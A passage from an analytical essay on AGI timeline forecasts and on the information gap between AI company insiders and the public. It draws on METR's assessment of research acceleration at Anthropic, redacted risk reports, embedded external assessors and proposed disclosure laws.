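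By July Wiblin had moved his own date about a year earlier. He cites useful AI agents, fast-growing revenue and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its research. He also notes that AI is still weak at messy work. For example, a café in Stockholm managed by an AI had about $18,000 in the bank when it opened and about $2,000 two months later. The AI had ordered 120 eggs even though the kitchen had no way to cook them.

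Christiano, who expects progress to be gradual, wrote in March that events had reached about the 90th percentile of the timelines he had held in 2019 and 2021. He added that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, which left people "flying blind".

In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a larger change in forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so fast in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate Patel hosted, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an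 intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

| Who | When | What they dated | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Agreement on the panel that AGI exists | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
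| Patel | November 2026 | AI equal to the best experts in every field | 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

The LEAP experts gave a later date than the researchers in the first row, although they answered 16 months later and their definition was easier to meet. That definition leaves out physical work and requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals on most tasks. Their date is also conditional on the panel reaching agreement before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Their question was partly about what experts will *say*, and some respondents may expect a long argument after AGI arrives. Such questions are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its first report after a reader found an error in how it presented one, according to the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

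Forecasts shifted more than the measured trend in AI progress. On Epoch's index, progress followed roughly the same line from late 2024 to mid-2026, while well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates later and then earlier again. Some of these revisions were a reasonable response to learning what the new scores meant in practice. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AI to finish eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

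### An event with no precedent

Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting ordinary events in the near future. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as other forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AGI may arrive more than 300 days from now, or in a way that no earlier case resembles.

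AI forecasters have the same limitation. In September 2026 AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest on current events. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did much worse on conditional questions (what will happen *if* something else does) than on ordinary ones. Claude's forecast of 0.05% for the Riemann hypothesis also suggests that skill at common questions may not carry over to rare ones.

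A good record of predicting benchmark results doesn't show who is right about AGI either. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that forecasters such as Lifland and Erdil can expect similar scores next year and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about how relevant the scores are to it. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions likewise had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk.

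One of the tournament's remaining questions is more directly about AGI: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one (0.99 ÷ 0.91), because both groups thought it unlikely. So the question can clearly show which group was better at foreseeing AGI only if AGI arrives, when it will be too late for the answer to serve as a warning.

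## What people inside the laboratories know that others do not

Most people who forecast AI progress work from public test scores, while the people training the models have much more information. The fullest public list of what those insiders can see comes from an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 12 August to 29 October studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and they published the assessment a week later.

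thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the data. Anthropic showed METR the scores of unreleased models on internal tests, the history of its efficiency gains, and the computing power it spent on training in each domain. METR also saw staff numbers, which employees had contributed to which advances, what the company spent on running AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done by itself. Cunningham and colleagues had asked for much of this to estimate whether AI can keep accelerating its own development.

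Insiders also know which training runs failed. Outsiders see only the successful model that was released, and can't tell whether it was the first attempt or the tenth. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, small models trained in the same way succeeded or failed by luck. If large models behave similarly, an insider who saw nine failures before the success should expect less from the next run than an outsider who saw only the success.

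Insiders can also run a model at a scale customers can't afford. A subscriber with the model OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem could not have run thousands of copies of it for days, and so could not have found out that it could solve the problem.

### How long the public waits

A company may finish training a model, give its staff access, publish some of the model's output and put the model on sale on different dates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, for example, has a chart of how much code staff produce that marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. How long outsiders wait therefore depends on which dates one compares.

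The table combines cases from earlier sections with two of the unreleased models in METR's assessment. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists both models. The date for GPT-4 comes from its system card, a document OpenAI published about the model's abilities and risks.

| What existed | Inside the company by | What the public got | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
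| GPT-4 | August 2022 | The model, in March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026 | News of its existence, on 5 November | Over 3 months, and still unreleased |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | September or October 2026 | News of its existence, on 5 November | About 2 months at most, and still unreleased |
| Internal version of Astra | Start of August 2026 or earlier | Its results in August, the model in September | At least a month for the model |
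| Navier–Stokes solution | 5 September 2026 | The announcement, on 8 September | 3 days |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 16 November 2026 | The proof, on 20 November | 4 days |

The wait between building a model and releasing it seems to have shrunk since GPT-4, but progress has also become faster. On Epoch's index, non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, and reasoning models gain 14. A seven-month wait at the old rate and a three-month wait at the new one both amount to 3.5 points of progress, so the amount hidden from the public may have changed little.

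The table covers only a few cases, all of which somebody eventually disclosed. It can't include abilities that companies are still hiding, so the waits look shorter than they are. A proof is also easier to announce than a general ability. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result within days, but we can't infer from that how long its system had been capable of such work.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

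METR measured the speed-up mainly with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering the interviews and unpublished data, most METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

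The rate of progress can double without a discontinuity. After one year at 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would be 0.9 years ahead of its old trend, and it could have gained that lead gradually over several models. An outsider who extended the old trend would still have underestimated Anthropic's position by almost a year of progress.

By Mowshowitz's reading, the estimated speed-up in progress was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to 1.9 once METR added the latest internal models, a difference well within the margin of error. The internal models matter more for how the estimate is interpreted. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out a single leap with Mythos Preview followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace, because they continue the faster trend. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that this had happened.

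A one-time gain also best explained Epoch's public data up to August. That explanation now looks wrong for Anthropic, and outsiders did not have the data to correct it. It may still hold for the industry's public record, because Epoch's index uses different tests and one company can speed up without pulling far ahead of its rivals.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, which mainly assists human researchers rather than working alone, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

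The estimate could be too high or too low. METR notes that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a recovery. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

METR could not check everything, because Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and the roughly 15 interviews avoided particularly sensitive topics. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can check far less than METR could. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, but it accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is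 ideal.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a report that Anthropic issued in August in a public and a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than a doubling. In the private one, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

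KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers could get the wrong impression without anyone lying, because "less than 2" and "about 2" are both fair descriptions of 1.97 but would lead a reader to make different plans.

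### How insiders misjudge their own speed

People who use AI every day can be badly wrong about what it does for them. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 programmers who had spent years on large open-source projects. The programmers listed tasks they needed to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?"), they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. But METR (2025) found that tasks took 19% longer with AI.

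If a job would have taken programmers 100 minutes without AI, it took them 119 minutes with AI, and they thought it had taken about 80. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5, even though they had just done the work. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study couldn't explain why.

The trial used AI tools from early 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown it found is out of date. When METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, the programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. METR (2026) quotes one who compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the new trial would tend to underestimate AI's benefits. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, in which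 programmers might be more willing to follow the rules.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that this argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including self-reports from a survey of staff who had used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and a framing that could affect the replies. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In addition, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

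METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. So the insiders were right about the risk, but their evidence gave outsiders no good reason to believe them.

Even for a single company, different measures of the speed-up vary widely:

| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple |
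|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up with Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with Claude Mythos 5 | About 6 |
| Staff estimates with the best internal model, autumn 2026 | About 12 |
| Growth in index scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 |

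The Opus 4.5 figures come from heavy users of the model. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reposted on LessWrong, suspected the figures were inflated. The later staff estimates come from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system.

Misperception can't explain the whole gap. If the staff who reported a twelvefold gain were wrong by the same factor of 1.5 as the programmers in the trial, the real gain would still be eightfold. But being faster at some tasks is different from making faster progress overall. Suppose AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

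1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8

which happens to be close to the rate METR measured. METR (2026) has tried to separate the two in a survey that asks people both how much faster they work with AI and how much more value they produce.

The eightfold rise in code has the same problem, and Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, still thinks it implies that AI coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can produce. If half of the work were coding and every project needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means people have changed how they work. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and other people at METR disagree with the conclusion.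 In the comments on Kwa's note, one reader described testing many more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often, so much of the extra code may go into ideas that fail.

### Money, secrecy, loyalty and shared belief

Insiders also have reasons to slant what they say. In autumn 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But it had also promised extra precautions if its models crossed certain thresholds, which gave it a reason to report slower progress. The August report understated progress, so outsiders who assume that a company always exaggerates would have corrected it in the wrong direction.

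In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win regulation that would suit the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. That may well be right, but they could still be mistaken.

Employees of an AI company also work among colleagues who share their expectations, so few people challenge them. Secrecy makes this worse, because outside critics can't examine the evidence. Loyalty can also bias employees' answers when a survey asks whether their own work has crossed a threshold that would slow the company down.

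Outsiders can allow for some of this. They can check a company's earlier statements against what came out later, and give more weight to measurements than to impressions, and to statements that go against the speaker's interests. For example, Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, about two months before the share sale. Critics like Sacks could say that even this was partly self-interested, because a slowdown would suit a company near the front.

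People can also discount insiders' claims too much. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Yet company staff had been saying publicly for months that their research was getting much faster.

### What outsiders can watch

Chip purchases and power use are hard to hide, because large data centres need building permits and grid connections. Chips and power limit how big a training run can be, so tracking them would help outsiders detect a secret project that relied on enormous computing power. But outsiders could not tell from this what the chips were doing. With this evidence alone, they would also have missed the acceleration at Anthropic, which did not come from faster growth in training compute, and they would miss the kind of algorithm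 Byrnes expects, which could run on a gaming graphics card.

Hiring can show which problems a company is working on, but it is becoming harder to interpret. A company may hire fewer people because AI is doing more of its research or because it is short of money.

Revenue shows whether customers find the models useful. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This apparent acceleration could come from Anthropic's rising share of the total. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the combined rate rises with Anthropic's share even if neither company speeds up. Revenue also comes from released products, so it is weak evidence about models that companies have not yet released.

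Published results can give earlier notice. OpenAI's mathematics papers in August revealed an internal version of Astra about a month before the public could use it. Outsiders can also learn something when researchers suddenly stop publishing, as Flyorov did, but he knew how much physicists normally published. AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if one began hiding something new.

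Outsiders can learn something from redactions. When Anthropic explained that it had removed information that could accelerate other developers, outsiders learned that the company believes it has methods its rivals lack, but not what those methods are or how well they work.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outsiders now get regular access to the laboratories' internal models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning.

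Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, whereas in the separate eleven-week assessment it could redact anything that wasn't already public. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

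OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. At Anthropic's recent pace, a three-month delay would hold back news of as much progress as used to take about six months.

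These assessors work at the companies' invitation, without the legal powers of a government bank examiner. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, but companies give it access and free use of their models. An assessor who publishes something embarrassing risks losing that access. It helps to have several assessors at one company, because they can check one another's conclusions even when the public can't see the evidence.

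### Should companies have to disclose their progress?

All of this access is voluntary, and the law requires much less. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The technology industry fiercely opposed New York's RAISE Act, another transparency measure, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. After METR's report, Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

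The case for a legal duty to disclose is that companies now choose what the public learns about them. Anthropic's August report made its progress look smaller than it was, and outsiders found out only because the company had let METR see the private version. A less cooperative company could have said nothing. Models can also do harm before release, since staff use them to write code and run experiments, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late.

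Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the main case against full disclosure in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The details are also commercially valuable, which is a reason to treat his argument with caution but not to dismiss it.

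McCandlish's objection applies much more strongly to methods than to results. A company can report that a new model exists, how it scores and how fast its research is moving without explaining how it got there. METR published its estimate of a doubling under such a restriction. Rivals can still learn something from results, and a company that learns it is behind may cut corners to catch up. Reporting confidentially to a government would reduce this risk. Companies might also start choosing tests that make their progress look slower, a problem that letting outside assessors choose the tests would reduce.

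In October METR proposed questions about the acceleration of AI research that it thinks the public needs answered to judge the risk of losing control of AI. A modest law along these lines might require each company to report a new model's scores to the government within a month of finishing its training. Under such a law, officials would have heard about Anthropic's Model 2 by the end of August 2026, more than two months before METR's report.
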